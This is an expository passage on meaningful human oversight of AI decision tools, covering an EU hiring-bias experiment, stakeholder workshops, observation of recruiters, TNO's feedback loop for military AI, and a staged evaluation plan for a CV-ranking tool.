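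About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those working alone somewhat favoured women, whereas those using the generic AI disadvantaged them. The fair AI removed most of the gender difference but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, warns that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

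The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than by chance. These overrides did not remove the AI's bias against women, though a firm that counted them would have concluded that its staff were overseeing the AI vigorously. The experiment rewarded good performance but not fairness, so professionals with a strong legal or personal reason to prevent discrimination might do better.

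### Workshops with the people affected

After the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues held interviews and small workshops with 13 of the professionals, who worked through some of the choices again and discussed their own biases. They also held workshops with 14 experts on fair AI and eight policymakers, but they describe no workshops with job applicants or borrowers. Professionals can explain why they rejected someone, but they are poorly placed to say what that person would have wanted them to consider.

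Asking people about their values in the abstract may not help much. Van den Bosch and colleagues asked participants whether age, gender, family situation or profession should affect who gets a scarce bed, and in which direction. The answers were unrelated to the decisions. The researchers suspect their questionnaire was unsuitable because it didn't evoke the emotions of a real choice. Their scoring may also have been flawed, since the score was slightly negative even when software programmed with a participant's stated values made every decision.

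A workshop for the CV tool could therefore start from particular cases. Applicants, including some the firm had rejected, would see anonymised CVs with the tool's ranking and reasons. Before discussing them as a group, each applicant would write down what the firm had overlooked, so the most confident speakers didn't set the agenda. Recruiters would discuss the same CVs separately. If applicants thought a two-year career break needed no explanation and recruiters thought it did, the team would have found a disagreement about which reasons count. Someone would still have to settle it, because applicants may want things that are unfair to other applicants.

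A company can also hold workshops and ignore what people say. Applied to the project itself, the tracking condition suggests asking whether the specification would have been different if the applicants had said something else. If the company has already fixed the criteria, the answer is no, and the workshop gives applicants no more control than the slider that shuffled posts at random. Before the workshop, the company should tell people which decisions are still open. Afterwards, it should publish what it changed, what it refused to change and why.

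### Watching people at work

An override may exist on the screen but not be a realistic option. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) holds that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because organisations implement oversight badly or the person lacks control over the system. To find out whether an override is a realistic option, a researcher has to see how the organisation works.

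Suppose a recruiter has five hours to review 100 applications, or three minutes each, and must fill in a nine-minute form whenever she overrides the tool. Ten overrides would take 90 minutes, leaving her time to finish only 70 applications. If her manager judges her by the number she completes, each override makes her look worse. A usability test would miss this problem because it would show only that she can fill in the form.

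An observer could sit with recruiters for several ordinary days, including the busiest, and record how long they spend on each application, when they hesitate and whom they ask for permission. The most informative moments may be when a recruiter doubts a ranking but leaves it unchanged, because the tool's log would record only that she accepted it. Recruiters may work more carefully when watched, so the observer should compare their pace with records from other days.

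The interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues give some indication of what such an observer might find. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. But these findings rest on what 13 volunteers said about their workplaces, and nobody had observed them there. Observation could show whether a recruiter who says she would question an unfair ranking does so when she has many applications left and little time.

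### TNO's feedback loop

TNO, a Dutch research institute, wants to consult stakeholders and also give them power. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) describes a *socio-technological feedback loop* for doing this, made up of four nested loops. Governance sets laws and principles, which limit the design. The design determines what users can configure for a mission, and the configuration limits what happens in operation. Problems in operation can lead people to reconsider any of the earlier stages.

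The work starts with a team that may include lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and campaign groups, all with a mandate to decide. For one system in one context, the team then:

1. assesses the risks of unintended harm
2. states the mission's goals and the values that apply
3. decides whether the system needs a "harm model", which expresses those goals and values as rules or mathematics
4. tests the system, for example in simulation
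5. judges whether people have meaningful human control, and goes round again if they don't.

After approving a system, the team keeps checking it periodically.

Elands and colleagues give the example of a UN compound under attack from small drones carrying grenades. Refugees are approaching on foot, and shooting down a drone above them could kill them. The commander avoids doing so while she can see on video where they are. When she loses the image, she switches the defences to automatic, because their designers built them not to attack drones above people. The team settled that priority in advance, so people still influence what the system does when the commander can't see enough to decide.

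But Elands and colleagues also say that the operator must take over if a situation goes beyond what the system was built to interpret. In this example, she would get control back when she couldn't see the refugees, so she would have the authority to decide without the ability to decide well. The team would need to plan for this too, perhaps with a second camera or a rule for ceasing fire.

Elands and colleagues acknowledge that no institution yet judges whether a team adequately represents all stakeholders. A formal body, probably the government, would choose the team's members. Refugees are unlikely to be on the team, though a campaign group might speak for them. TNO has continued to develop the method, and *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) traces it from governance to operation.

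According to Nordic Defence Sector, a NATO research group also described human control as part of a complex system of people and technology, and found that experts widely agree on the need for it but not on what it involves. NATO released the group's report on 14 January 2026 (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*). A NATO symposium on information warfare concluded that researchers from several disciplines still had to work together to develop robust metrics for human control (proceedings published by NATO STO). Developers therefore can't adopt a finished set of methods from NATO.

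### A plan in four stages

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that human control should guide every phase of analysis, design and evaluation. For the CV tool, engineers and social scientists could divide the work like this:

| Stage | Engineers | Social scientists | Finding that stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
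| Concept | Check which relevant qualities a CV can show | Ask recruiters and applicants what should count, and watch how recruiters screen now | Nobody with the power to change or stop the tool will answer for it |
| Prototype | Run paired cases and plant misranked applications | Have recruiters think aloud, and hold workshops with applicants | The tool can't respond to a reason that the team considers essential |
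| Trial | Measure hits and false alarms during ordinary work | Watch recruiters under their normal targets, and interview them in confidence | Recruiters can't both meet their targets and correct bad rankings, and the firm won't change the targets |
| Use | Repeat the tests after every update | Repeat the interviews, and follow up complaints from rejected applicants | Nobody on the current staff understands the tool well enough to answer for it |

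Stopping means pausing the project until someone has fixed the problem. At the concept stage this takes little effort, since a few interviews may reveal that the head of recruitment expects the software company to answer for rejections while the company expects her to. If they discover this only after launch, an applicant may already have suffered from it.

Someone outside the recruiters' chain of command should conduct the interviews, because people who won't challenge their employer's guidelines may not criticise its software to their manager either. The interviews also need repeating, because a short trial could end before recruiters grow comfortable enough with the software to stop paying full attention. One Tesla driver reported that this had happened with the car's system.

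### When test scores and interviews disagree

Suppose recruiters in the trial move up 85% of the planted applications, above the 80% minimum, but nine out of 12 tell an interviewer that they don't feel in control. Averaging the two results would be meaningless, so the team has to find out what the recruiters mean by this.

If the recruiters mean that overrides get them into trouble, the test may have measured the wrong conditions. For example, if the firm suspended its targets during the trial, the engineers should repeat the test with the targets in force. If the recruiters mean that they can't tell when the tool is wrong, the score is better evidence than their impression, and they may only need feedback on their decisions. But if they say that the tool makes the rejections and they only process them, no hit rate would resolve the objection. They don't regard the decisions as theirs, so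 the forward link is missing, and the project should stop until the firm has changed the job or given the responsibility to someone else.

People can also be content but perform badly. The team should then rely on the test results for questions of performance, but it should first ask people why they acted as they did. In the experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, some participants deliberately sent a severely ill but fairly fit patient to a ward to keep an intensive-care bed free for someone sicker. Each such decision could count as a violation of the guidelines, but by planning ahead these participants followed the guidelines more closely for the patients as a group. An engineer who looked only at individual decisions might have treated this planning as an error to correct, although the human was there to provide that judgement.

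The team should agree before the trial which kind of evidence will settle each question and who will decide unclear cases. Otherwise the people who want to launch can choose whichever result suits them. If a disagreement is still unresolved by the planned launch date, the tool should stay in trial.
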